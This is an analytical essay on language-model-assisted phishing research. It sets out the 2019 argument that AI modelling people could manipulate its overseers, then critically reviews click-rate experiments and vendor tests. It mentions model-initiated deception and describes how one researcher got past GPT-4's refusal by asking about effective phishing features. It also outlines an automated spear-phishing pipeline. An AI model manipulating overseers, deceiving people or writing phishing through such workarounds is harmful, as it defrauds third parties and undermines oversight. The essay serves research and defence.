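# Phishing and fraud with language models: experiments, threat reports and the question of whose goals did the harm

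## The 2019 warning about AI that models people, and how phishing tests measure harm

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends an email or text that seems to come from a bank, an employer or a colleague, hoping the recipient will click a link, give up a password or pay. It is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over money, access or information rather than breaking into a machine. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write these messages on request. Since 2023, researchers have tested model-written emails, scam conversations and voice calls on real people and compared them with human work, while AI companies and police forces have published accounts of how criminals use the same tools.

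AI safety researchers worried about machines that manipulate people before language models were used for fraud. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) argued that an AI with a good model of people is only a short step from an AI that manipulates them. Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI. They expected the danger to come from a system that had gone wrong, which is different from what happened in fraud with language models. These fraud cases can be used to check that expectation, because the models predict people rather well and have helped to deceive some of them.

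### The argument of 2019

The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Nobody knows how to write down what people value, so most safety proposals of the time had the system learn it from what people say they want, how they behave or which outputs they approve. Kumar and Garrabrant call the result a human model, and they also use the term for models that imitate other parts of human thinking. In plain terms, it is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. One of their examples is a program that predicts very accurately whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome.

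A program like that captures approval, and people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. The worry about less independent audits starts from this gap between approval and benefit. Suppose a city wants an AGI to design its transit system, and officials check the design before they build it. If the AGI contains no human model, a design that looks good to the officials is decent evidence of a good design. If it does, it may have fitted the design to the officials' judgement at the expense of how well the trains run, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

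They also worry that bugs could do more damage in a system with detailed information about human preferences, since an error as small as a flipped sign might make it work against exactly what people want. Outsiders might extort a system that cares about those preferences by threatening to act against them. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a simulation mind crime. A system that models goal-directed creatures might also end up with goal-directed parts that nobody intended, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models raise this risk only a little.

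The passage on manipulation comes under the heading of bugs and extends the point about audits. Besides bad transit plans, overseers want to catch a system that might break into computers its builders thought secure, hide its activity or manipulate the builders outright. So far the passage claims only that a good psychological model makes the system much more able to do all of this, because the system can use it to predict which mistakes the overseers will make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will respond to different behaviour.

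Kumar and Garrabrant also write that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Two systems are close in this space if a small error in construction would turn one into the other. Builders make errors, so systems close to the intended design should be safe too. A system that predicts people needs much the same knowledge as one that uses its predictions to steer them, and builders aiming for the first could produce the second by mistake.

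They write of mistakes "we" might make and of a system "outright manipulating us", and "we" here are the people who build and check the system. The warning is about a faulty system that manipulates its own overseers, without any user having asked it to deceive anyone.

Ill-intentioned outsiders do turn up in the passage headed "Threats", but they come at the problem from the other side. Kumar and Garrabrant suppose that a system has learned its builders' values correctly, cares about satisfying them and has poor security. Anyone who stands to gain from manipulating that system now has something to threaten. This is extortion of the AI, with human values as the hostage. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a fake invoice is doing something else: he is the user, the model does what he asks, and the loss falls on a third person who may never have touched the system. (One could say that a criminal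 who talks a model out of its refusals is manipulating it. That is as near as the passage comes to present-day fraud, and even then no threat is involved.)

The essay was about the first AGI systems and states that its arguments are not meant to be decisive, so it would be unfair to fault it for failing to predict phishing gangs. It is still worth testing against fraud because its two claims apply under different conditions. If human models make deception easier, they make it easier for anyone who directs the system, which is all a criminal needs. The claim about distance matters only if the system arrives at deception through its own error.

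### What "close" means

Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, addressed each worry in written comments on the essay. He discounted nearly all of them but accepted the point about manipulation. By February 2021, when he and Garrabrant recorded a conversation about their remaining disagreement, Garrabrant had changed his explanation of what "close" meant.

He still thought that a system that models people might slide into manipulating them, but his main concern had become that the two are hard to tell apart, even for an observer who can look inside the system. He guessed that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to tell whether a superintelligent machine is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it is trying to manipulate a person or to help by legitimate means. So he wanted researchers to explore powerful systems that work on science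 and engineering and do not think about people at all. Any sign of human modelling in such a system would be a warning, and overseers would not need to judge whether it was harmless.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and he thought that systems without human models would struggle to compete. He also disagreed about where human models come from. He proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people, and said that the score depends mostly on the task and much less on the source of the training feedback. He said a system that designs transistors would learn mainly about transistors, even if people gave the feedback. Garrabrant pressed him on feedback in which people judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself, and Shah conceded that this adds much more information about humans. For a physics system he put it at ten times as much, a number he said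 he had made up. For sales or marketing he thought the addition would be about 1%, because those tasks already involve so much information about people.

Phishing is about as similar to sales as any crime, so it belongs at the top of Shah's scale. Garrabrant's version of closeness also applies, but in a way that neither man discussed. A request for an email in which the IT department asks staff to reset their passwords could come from an IT department, a firm that runs phishing drills or a thief, and the best answer is much the same text each time. Even a perfect view of the model's internals would not show which of them was asking, because the difference lies in what the user plans to do with the email.

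### Human models by default, and some terms

Kumar and Garrabrant thought that developers should decide early whether to build human models at all. MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) highlighted their statement that human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all. Language models learn from human text, and Kumar and Garrabrant also wrote that an AI that learns from human text and video is much more likely to develop human models than one that learns in a computer-generated virtual world.

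A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, most of it written by people. What people write next depends on what they know, want and fear, so the training favours any internal pattern that tracks these things. To continue an email exchange about an overdue invoice, for example, a model has to predict how a nervous accounts clerk replies to an impatient supplier. Developers usually train the model further on human judgements about which of two answers is better, which brings it close to the essay's example of a program that predicts approval. Good predictions are enough for a human model in the sense used here, whether or not they amount to understanding.

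Phishing comes in several forms, and the studies do not always test the same one. In generic phishing, an attacker sends the same message to many people. In spear phishing, the attacker writes to one recipient using facts about that person. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It cites an industry figure that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If that figure is even roughly right, it explains why cheap personalisation would matter. Voice phishing uses a telephone call or voice message. In romance-baiting, the fraudster builds an online relationship over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment.

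Two more terms distinguish harms by whose goal led to them. Misuse is harm in which a person supplies the harmful goal and the model helps to carry it out. Model-initiated deception is deception that a model begins in pursuit of a task, though nobody asked it to deceive, as happened in an incident in 2026. Some cases are harder to classify. If a user asks a model to get a refund for a late parcel and it makes up a story about a dying grandmother, this is model-initiated deception, because the user's goal was innocent and the lie came from the model. If a user orders a scam and the model improvises a lie that the user had not thought of, it is still misuse, because the user had already supplied the harmful goal.

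Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it, in success rate, reach, speed or cost. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift more strictly, as the marginal advantage that a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. By that definition, a well-written phishing email is little evidence of uplift by itself, since criminals had well-written phishing emails before. The same paper criticizes existing studies of harmful uplift, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for having too few participants and often lacking a control condition.

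### What a fair test needs

In a typical experiment, researchers send test emails to employees or volunteers and record the click rate, the share of recipients who press the link. They should assign the emails at random. Suppose an experimenter sends spear phishing to staff with a page on the university website and generic phishing to staff without one. The click rates may then differ mostly because professors and technicians read their mail differently, rather than because of the emails. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly if the groups are large enough. When about 5% of people click, a group of 100 gives a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way. Distinguishing a 5% click rate from a 7% one by the usual statistical standards takes about 2,200 people in each group. Small studies can detect only large differences, such as thirty or forty points.

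Researchers also need to compare the model's attack with a strong human-made one, called the human baseline, because a weak baseline makes the model look better than it is. Czybik and colleagues judged nine earlier studies by four criteria: whether the model personalised its emails, whether the researchers ran a real-world test on a large number of recipients (typically over 1,000), whether they included generic phishing written by people, and whether they included spear phishing written by people. None of the nine met the last criterion. The list leaves out *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), which did include spear phishing by human experts and found that automated emails drew the same click rate.

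Even a good baseline supports only one comparison. If a model matches an expert, the expert saves time and perhaps gains nothing else, while an unskilled beginner gains the expert's success rate. The same click rates therefore imply quite different uplift for different criminals, and few experiments include beginners.

A test that compares a model with a human author should give both the same facts. If the model has read five web pages about a target and the human has only a name and a job title, the test mostly measures the value of the web pages. Czybik and colleagues gave their human author the same information and the same set of invented senders as the models. They also limited the author to seven minutes per target, five for research and two for writing. That limit is reasonable for comparing ways to mass-produce phishing messages, but it makes the test weak evidence about a spy who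 spends a month on one executive.

Keeping AI out of the human baseline has also become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology and chemistry, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants in the control group can use a commercial chatbot after hours. In phishing research, a collection of real phishing emails from recent years may well include some that a model wrote. A researcher who used it as the human baseline would then be comparing model-written emails partly with other model-written emails.

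Ethics boards and employers also constrain these tests. The university in the study by Czybik and colleagues required a briefing that told all staff to expect a phishing exercise. The researchers cite earlier work in which people clicked more often without such a warning, so they regard their click rates as a lower bound. If the warning makes everyone equally cautious, the comparison between emails is still valid, though the absolute click rates don't apply to a real attack. But the warning might affect some emails more than others. People who have just read a lesson on fake password resets may become better at spotting those and no better at spotting a fake conference invitation.

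Other researchers don't send anything to targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites the ethical problems of a direct test and relies on ratings instead. One group of participants rated three model-written spear-phishing emails and two harmless ones. A second group rated three real spear-phishing emails, from an industry collection, and two harmless ones. The ratings show whether the emails look suspicious to people asked to examine them, but attackers target people going through their inboxes on an ordinary day, who are in a different frame of mind.

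### Why clicks are a weak measure of harm

A click costs the victim little in most cases. The attacker profits when the click leads to something: a password typed into a fake login page, a payment, a way into the company's network. The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in money or access for the attacker. For a simple campaign,

victims = messages sent × share delivered × click rate × conversion rate.

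Most experiments measure only the click rate. Researchers commonly have the spam filter let their test emails through, so they don't compare how many would normally be delivered. The link leads to a page that explains the exercise, so they also don't measure how many people would have entered a password. The number of messages an attacker can send depends on cost and effort, which some studies estimate separately. In an invented example, an expert sends 100 emails with a 20% click rate and gets 20 clicks, while a model sends 10,000 with a 10% click rate and gets 1,000. The model would do fifty times the damage if the same share of people who clicked went on to enter a password. That share may differ between emails, since a fake conference invitation can attract many curious people who click but leave when asked for a password.

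Company data from 2026 show how widely clicks and password submissions can diverge. Pistachio, a company that sells phishing training, sends simulated attacks to its customers' employees. In *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, it counts 2,473,158 simulations at 1,288 organisations over twelve months. The findings are based on only 648 organisations with a full year of records, and 123,692 users. The analysis of change over time uses 354,962 simulations, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*. That is about a seventh of the total, but still far more than any academic experiment on phishing can run.

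Clicks and leaked passwords both rose over the first six months of training and then fell. Between the sixth month and the twelfth, clicks fell by 27% and leaked passwords by 41%, so a click in the twelfth month was about a fifth less likely to lead to a leaked password than one in the sixth. Clicks alone would therefore have understated the improvement, though with a different mix of emails they could as easily overstate it.

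A click rate depends on the email as well as the reader, so the rise in the first half of the year may not mean that employees became less careful. At six months the company was sending 3.5 tests per person, up from 2.6 at three months, and it classed half of them as hard. A falling click rate can also mislead, as Pistachio points out, because people learn to recognise a handful of templates and stay just as easy to fool with a new one.

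Pistachio's interpretation deserves some suspicion, because the company sells tests that adapt their difficulty to each user and concludes that customers need tests of varying difficulty. It describes the 648 organisations as a "like-for-like cohort", but Pogorelec reports that the groups compared at three, six, nine and twelve months overlap without being identical, so some of the change may come from who was in each group. The number of tests per person also dropped by a fifth after the peak, from 3.5 to 2.8. If the company counted clicks per person, that drop alone could explain much of the 27% fall. Pistachio celebrates that users ended the year reporting suspicious emails 1.8 times as often as they clicked them, but this ratio improved because clicks fell faster than reports, which fell by 19% over the second half. These problems don't undo the basic finding that clicks, leaks and reports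 change at different rates.

The period over which clicks are counted matters just as much. Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) gives the share of people who clicked at least once in the year as 26.35% in design departments, 28.53% among IT staff and 41.31% in construction. These figures are compatible with the single-digit click rates of many experiments, because someone with a 3% chance of clicking any one email has a 31% chance of clicking at least one in twelve. A real attacker often needs only one success per organisation, so the yearly figure may be more useful to a company. The share of people who give away their passwords matters more than either click rate. On the first test, 1.57% of users did so, which is equivalent to about eight people in a firm of 500.

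Some frauds involve no link, so counting clicks can't measure them. A caller might persuade a pensioner to read out a bank code, or a romance-baiter might spend weeks in friendly chat with a target. Tests of these frauds have to measure other outcomes, such as whether the target gives up the information or does what the scammer asks.

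## The first comparisons of model-written and human-written phishing emails

The first tests date from 2023 to 2025, and most used GPT-4 or an early version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has replaced those models several times since, so the click rates below are a poor guide to what a criminal could achieve with a model from late 2026. The test designs still matter because they limit what anyone can conclude from the results.

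### Emails to MPs that nobody sent

For *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), Hazell generated a different email for each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament. He had GPT-4 write a short program that copied the Wikipedia page of every MP elected in 2019. He then used GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, to turn each page into a short biography.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse requests for spear-phishing emails, so Hazell asked it instead which features make such emails work. It listed personal details, relevance to the recipient's work, appeals to emotions such as fear and curiosity, and a sender with authority. He put these features and an MP's biography into a single prompt, and the model wrote the email.

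The samples Hazell printed show how quickly the models were improving. GPT-3 wrote an email about the British economy that could have gone to any MP. GPT-4's email praised the recipient's languages and knowledge of European affairs, mentioned a family background in the trade unions and attached a report on inequality in the constituency. Hazell conceded that parts of the emails were exaggerated or contrived.

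Hazell had no formal background in security, and he needed only a few hours for the main steps. An email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. He calculated that a thousand emails would cost $10 and take less than two hours with Claude, Anthropic's model. By 2026 the cost had fallen to $0.002 to $0.004 per tailored email in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*.

He thought the low cost would change who gets targeted. Attackers who research every victim by hand have to be selective, so they go after the few people who hold most of the money and power. If a tailored email costs a cent, it is also worth writing one to people with much less of either.

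That argument depends on the emails working. Hazell showed that tailored emails were feasible and cheap, but he sent none of them, so he had no click rate to report. MPs are also unusually easy to research, since every one of them has a Wikipedia page. An accounts clerk might appear only in a staff directory, and a model given just a name and job title will write a much vaguer email.

### Starbucks offers on a university campus

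In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent phishing emails to 112 people they had recruited through flyers and mailing lists at a university. The researchers asked participants about their hobbies, the brands they bought and the newsletters they read. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails but didn't mention phishing or that clicks would be tracked.

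The answers had few themes in common, and the researchers wanted comparable emails, so they chose Starbucks for everyone. Several participants had named the brand, and a new café had just opened near the campus. The researchers then randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 28. The control group got an existing phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers. The second group got an offer of a $25 gift card that GPT-4 had written from a one-sentence request. The third got an email that the researchers had written by hand using a set of rules called the V-Triad, and the fourth got text from GPT-4 that the researchers had improved using the same rules.

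The V-Triad is a guide to writing deceptive messages, drawn from real phishing emails. It has three parts:

- Credibility is whether the message looks genuine. A well-known brand, a logo, the recipient's name or a familiar sender all help.
- Compatibility is whether it makes sense for this person to receive the message now. A link to next term's timetable works on students who are waiting for one, and fails at any other university however good it looks.
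- Customizability, despite its name, is about whether the message behaves as people expect. Marketing emails have an unsubscribe link, for example, and login pages ask for a code in a familiar way.

The hand-written email therefore had a logo, the participant's name, the name of the university, a button to claim the card and an unsubscribe link.

| Email | Click rate | Time to prepare for 112 people | Revenue per victim needed to break even |
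|---|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email (control) | 19–28% | 15 minutes | $1.17 |
| GPT-4 | 30–44% | 5 minutes | $0.25 |
| V-Triad, by hand | 69–79% | 590 minutes | $13.30 |
| GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 43–81% | 127 minutes | $4.40 |

The click rates are ranges because the researchers didn't know how many people had seen the emails. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered a later message about their reward, a real gift card, and some students said they rarely checked their email. The low figure in each range counts everyone in the group, while the high figure leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered the follow-up survey. Nearly half of the combined group was left out this way, so its about twelve clicks come to 43% of the whole group or 81% of those who remained.

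The high figures are probably too high, because anyone who clicked counted as active, while people who ignored the email counted only if they filled in a survey. Some of those left out must have seen the email, distrusted it and ignored the survey. The low figures are probably too low, because they treat people who never opened their inbox as people who resisted.

With about 28 people in a group, each rate also has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points or more. GPT-4's lead over the control email, 30% against 19%, could easily be due to chance. The hand-written email's lead over GPT-4's is too large for that, but it doesn't reflect the writing alone, because GPT-4's email lacked the logo and didn't name the university. Heiding and colleagues concluded that the combined method did as well as the manual one or better. That holds for the high figures, 81% against 79%, but on the low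 figures the combined method is 26 points behind.

All the rates are high for phishing, partly because the participants had agreed to receive marketing emails and anyone who didn't click got the same email again three days later.

The last two columns of the table come from the researchers' estimate of what each method would cost an attacker whose time is worth $100 an hour. To break even, each victim has to bring in

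cost of preparation ÷ (number of recipients × click rate).

The manual method took 590 minutes of work, which cost about $983. With 112 recipients and a click rate of 66% (slightly below the reported rate), that comes to $13.30 per victim. GPT-4's email costs only 25 cents. The calculation counts every click as a successful theft, which makes all four methods look better than they are.

A low break-even point doesn't always mean a higher profit. From the same 112 people, the manual email would catch about 74 victims and GPT-4's about 34. The extra 40 victims cost another $975 in labour, so the manual method earns more if a victim is worth more than about $24. An attacker with a long list of addresses would still choose GPT-4, because he could spend the 590 minutes on thousands of other people. Heiding and colleagues also estimated that fully automated spear phishing would cost 34 cents per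 victim, assuming that the automated emails would do as well as the hand-written ones, which nobody had yet tested.

### Emails from a colleague's account

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues ran the next, far larger test with the security team of a public university that had about 9,000 staff (*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing*, 2024). They studied lateral phishing, in which the attacker takes over an account inside the organisation and writes from it to the owner's colleagues.

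The paper covers phishing exercises from January to November 2023, but a model wrote the emails only in November. People wrote all the others, and the click rate for those rose from 2.3% in August, when the emails were about password resets and payment details, to 26.6% in October. One of the October emails seemed to come from the recipient's supervisor and asked for pictures for a presentation. Because click rates varied this much among human-written emails, a comparison of model and human authors has to keep the topic and the sender fixed.

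The first paper compared emails on different topics. The human-written emails, sent in October, were about a presentation and an urgent request from the personnel department, while GPT-4's emails, sent in November, were about a holiday party and new menus in the dining halls. The human-written emails drew more clicks (26.56% against 16.69%), but similar shares of staff entered data on the fake page (7.29% and 6.81%). Some of the difference must come from the topics, since few people would enter a password to read a menu, and only 0.21% of the menu email's recipients entered data.

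Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues replaced this comparison with a fairer one in a revised paper, *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024). They gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same three prompts, then sent the six resulting emails to 9,129 staff in a single exercise. Each email went to roughly 1,500 people.

| Topic and apparent sender | Clicked: professional | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: professional | Entered data: GPT-4 |
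|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional development, from the recipient's supervisor | 21.67% | 21.34% | 10.64% | 11.07% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse, from a university address | 6.66% | 10.34% | 2.51% | 4.19% |
| Offer of remote work, from an unknown colleague | 4.47% | 4.84% | 1.18% | 0.93% |
| All three | 10.92% | 12.15% | 4.77% | 5.38% |

GPT-4 did at least as well as the professional overall. Its small lead was about 55 clicks, almost all from the eclipse email, which drew about 54 more clicks than it would have if it had only matched the professional's version. Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but it just misses the threshold on the usual two-sided test. The difference in data entered could easily be due to chance.

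Nine thousand recipients are enough to measure how well each of the six emails worked, but the experiment has only three pairs of emails for comparing the two writers, so the result is less firm than it may look. GPT-4 may be better at writing about topical events, or the professional may have written a weaker email than usual about the eclipse. Finding out which would take dozens of emails from each writer, and preferably several writers.

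The researchers also edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, degree of personalisation and urgency. They kept the changes small and tried to preserve the writing style, which is sensible for comparing style alone. But much of a skilled fraudster's success depends on choosing whom to impersonate and what to ask for, and the researchers had fixed those choices through the prompts and edits.

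Those choices mattered far more than whether a person or a model wrote the email. For both writers, emails from a supervisor drew more than four times as many clicks as the job offer. In a survey of 34 of the 463 people who had entered data, respondents' agreement that the internal address had influenced their trust averaged 4.77 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.43 for the email's urgency. With so few of them surveyed, the most embarrassed victims may well be missing. Both writers had the internal address from the start because the exercise imitated accounts that an attacker had already taken over, whereas a real attacker would first have to break into one.

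### Three companies, and the trouble of getting an email delivered

Weinz and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests, with 36,699 recipients in three organisations. They compared a conventional phishing email with one that used a QR code and one written by a language model. The link in the emails led to a fake Microsoft login page.

Their model summarised a company's weaknesses from a website where employees rate their employers, and identified the company's favourite topics from its LinkedIn posts. It then used this information, along with press releases, to write a short introduction to an invented staff survey on one of those topics. The introduction was tailored to the company but was the same for every employee.

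According to Czybik and colleagues, who ran the later experiment with 7,741 university staff, click rates passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and the model's email sometimes beat the older formats. But the smallest company received only 60 emails across the three kinds. If each kind went to twenty people, a 30% click rate there would mean six people clicked.

Cost estimates that cover only the text leave out the work of setting up and delivering a phishing email. For the small company, Weinz and colleagues rented a server for $4 a month and bought a lookalike domain for $9. These costs were trivial, but Gmail put their trial messages in the junk folder, other providers blocked them entirely, and Google's browser protection blocked the fake login page. The researchers got round this by asking the company to let their sender through its filter and asking Google to unblock the page.

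Criminals can't ask their victims' employers to help get emails past spam filters, but they have other methods. Heiding and colleagues avoided the filters by sending their Starbucks emails in batches of ten from a Gmail account with a long history of harmless use. That works for 112 people but is slow for 100,000. Delivery may therefore still limit an attacker even when a model makes the text almost free, and these tests can't show how much of the saving would remain.

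### Tests by companies that sell protection

Two companies with a commercial interest in phishing defense ran similar contests. IBM sells security services, including those of X-Force Red, a team that tries to break into clients' systems with their permission. Hoxhunt sells phishing training.

In 2023 IBM's X-Force Red compared one of its own phishing emails with one written by ChatGPT. IBM reported that the team usually takes about 16 hours to produce a phishing email, while ChatGPT took five minutes and five prompts. About 1,600 employees of a healthcare organisation took part, and each email went to 800 of them, according to SecurityWeek. The ABA Banking Journal reported click rates of 14% for the human-written email and 11% for ChatGPT's.

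IBM attributed the human lead to emotional intelligence, personalisation and a shorter, better subject line. But the lead was only three percentage points, which is slightly too small to rule out chance with 800 people on each side. The difference in time is much more persuasive. Even if the human email really is better, few criminals would spend two working days to raise a click rate from 11% to 14%.

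Three organisations had agreed to take part, but two withdrew after reading both emails because they expected too many employees to fall for them. The one that stayed may have had more confidence in its staff, perhaps with reason, so the rates might be higher at other employers. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two emails.

Hoxhunt repeated its contest and reported that model-written phishing emails were 31% less effective than its human experts' emails in 2023, 10% less effective in November 2024 and 24% more effective by March 2025. The trend is plausible, given how much the models improved over those two years. But the figures are relative, so they could also have risen because the experts' emails got worse or because employees learned to recognise the experts' style.

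IBM and Hoxhunt have different commercial interests in their results. IBM's result made the hackers it hires out look good, while Hoxhunt's latest result suggests that last year's training is no longer enough, which could help it sell new training. I would trust either company's numbers more if a group with nothing to sell had repeated the test.

### What the models knew about the recipients

Hazell's emails used facts about individuals, but he didn't send them. In the academic tests that sent emails, the models had almost no information about the recipients. Heiding and colleagues collected personal details from every participant but then used a single Starbucks offer for each group. Bethany and colleagues asked GPT-4 and the professional for "a generic email" in all three prompts. In the study by Weinz and colleagues, the model had information about the recipients' employer.

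The first experiment by Bethany and colleagues included a small test of personalisation. GPT-4 wrote two versions of the holiday-party email from the recipient's supervisor, one using the recipient's first name and the other beginning "Hi Team". The version with the name had a click rate of 20.05%, compared with 25.56% for the version without it. About 10% of the recipients of each version entered data. Perhaps a request to the whole team seemed more natural for a party. Office software has been able to insert first names for decades, so this comparison does not test what a language model can do with knowledge of a person.

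The tests show that by 2023 GPT-4 could word a deceptive email about as well as a professional, and much faster. This could help fraudsters who write poor English, but none of the tests included beginners, so nobody measured how much. Researchers and security teams supplied most of the psychology, such as the ideas that students would want free coffee and that employees would obey their supervisors, and the model wrote the text.

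Sending one template to thousands of staff hardly tests a model's ability to predict how particular people will react, which is what worried Kumar and Garrabrant. To test that, researchers have to let a model study each recipient and write to that person alone, then count the clicks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues did this with 101 people, and Czybik and colleagues did it on a much larger scale.

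## Two Harvard-led studies of emails to students and older people

In 2024 a group led by Fred Heiding at Harvard had language models carry out every step of spear phishing, from researching a person to sending the email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported how 101 volunteers reacted, and a journal published a revised version in 2026. In 2025 Heiding worked with the news agency Reuters on a simpler test, in which chatbots wrote phishing emails aimed at older people.

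### A tool that looks people up

The tool started with each volunteer's sign-up form, which listed a university and a field of study or work. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for the person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and wrote a profile of their interests, projects and collaborators. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profile to write an email with a link. The tool then sent the email and recorded any click.

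People still wrote the prompt, which ran to more than 2,000 characters. It drew on the V-Triad, the guide to deceptive messages that the group had used in 2023, and on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, such as authority and scarcity. The prompt therefore covered what makes people click in general, and the model had to find out about one person and pick the facts that would make an offer attractive to them. This is much closer to the modeling of people that worried Kumar and Garrabrant than offering everybody a Starbucks voucher is. In one sample email, the tool wrote to a member of the research team, mentioned the recipient's recent paper on phishing detection and offered a place on a related project.

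Heiding and colleagues checked 51 of the profiles and judged 88% accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and the other 4% (two profiles) described someone else. The researchers were grading their own tool, and the volunteers were relatively easy to profile. A university and a field are enough to identify even someone with a common name, and academics have many papers and staff pages online. The 88% figure would probably be lower for warehouse workers, or for anyone the attacker knows only by name.

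To see how much time the tool saved, two of the researchers did the same job by hand for four targets. They spent an average of 23 and a half minutes on research and ten on writing, about 34 minutes per target. The tool took no human time and cost about four cents per email. When people checked and corrected its work, they needed 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email, which the researchers call a 92% saving. (Their profit model uses 4 minutes and 24 seconds for the same work, which would make the saving 87%.) Four targets are very few, but the saving would still be large even if manual work took half as long.

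### Clicks in four groups

The researchers recruited the volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. As in 2023, they told people to expect targeted marketing emails and didn't mention phishing. They then randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Group | Email | Clicked |
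|---|---|---|
| Control | Invitation to a paid research workshop, adapted from real spam | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Human experts | One invitation to join research projects, the same for everyone | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Automated | A different email for each person | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Automated with human help | A different email for each person, checked and sometimes edited | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The last two groups got nearly the same treatment. The human helpers corrected the research for 8% of the emails and changed the text of 48%, and three-quarters of those changes were minor, such as a different word or two. Across both groups, 28 of 51 people clicked (55%).

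Unlike in most phishing exercises, the researchers didn't ask anyone to let their emails through filters. They report that no filter blocked a model-written email, whereas filters had stopped several of the real spam texts they tried out for the control group. This is some evidence that fresh, personal text passes filters more easily. We can infer little about mass mailing from it, because the researchers sent only 51 such emails, in small batches.

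The volunteers also explained why they had trusted or distrusted the email. About 40% of those who answered in the two automated groups gave the email's personal content as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. One volunteer wrote that the email "included relevant information about my research, which made me trust it". The sender's address was the most common reason for suspicion. These shares are rough because the researchers sorted the answers together through discussion, rather than independently and then comparing results.

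According to the preprint, only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Of those 60, 44 clicked, so only 16 people were certainly active and didn't click. The other 41 may have seen through the email or not opened it, so the click rate among people who read the emails could be well above 54%.

### Whether 54% against 54% is a draw

The automated emails beat the spam used as a control by 42 percentage points, far too large a difference to be due to chance. The evidence that they matched the human experts is much weaker. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 28 points either way, so the model could have been far better or far worse than the experts. Heiding and colleagues had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 people to detect a large effect. That was sensible for the comparison with spam, but showing that two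 methods work about equally well takes a much larger experiment.

The experts and the model also had different tasks. The experts, who were the researchers themselves, wrote one email for their whole group, inviting students from any background to apply for research posts. They used very little information beyond the fact that everyone in the group studied or worked at a university, so strictly speaking this was generic phishing aimed at a well-chosen audience. The model wrote a separate email to each recipient using a profile of that person.

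It's unclear which side this favoured. A person who had read the same web pages as the model might have written something better than either email. Or the extra facts may have added nothing, since an email without them did just as well. If so, the experiment is weak evidence that researching each victim doesn't help an attacker, at least when the victims have as much in common as university students do. Heiding and colleagues argue that the experts' email would fail with a more varied audience, which seems right, but they didn't test it.

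To separate the value of the facts from the skill of the writer, an experiment would have to vary one and hold the other fixed. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) took a step toward this by giving a model increasing amounts of workplace information and asking people to judge the resulting messages, but it recorded only what people said they would do.

A formatting mistake makes the draw even less reliable. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link was meant to cover a few words but also covered the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, or about 72%. Since 13 of the 24 clicked in all, only 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended clicked, or about 38%.

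Heiding and colleagues suggest that the large link drew the eye, or that an obvious mistake made the sender seem human. Some people may also have tapped the link by accident. The researchers note that the effect could be noise, and a gap of this size between such small groups would occur by chance about one time in eight. But the error makes the human baseline uncertain. If it did raise the click rate, a correct expert email would have had a rate of roughly 38%, about 16 points below the model's. With 13 people in one group, that difference would also be too small to rule out chance.

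The researchers present the result as a big improvement on 2023, when Heiding and colleagues found that GPT-4's unaided email got far fewer clicks than a human-written one. The model's click rate rose, but a good part of the narrowing came from the human rate falling by at least 15 points. The offer also changed from coffee to research work, so neither change in click rate is much evidence about writing skill. The researchers' own ratings also suggest progress, since they would have left 71% of the 2024 emails unchanged, compared with 25% of those from 2023. However, the 2023 figures are all multiples of 25%, so they may come from as few as four emails.

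All the rates are probably too high to apply to an ordinary inbox, as in 2023. Even the adapted spam had a rate of 12%, more than twice what the researchers had expected.

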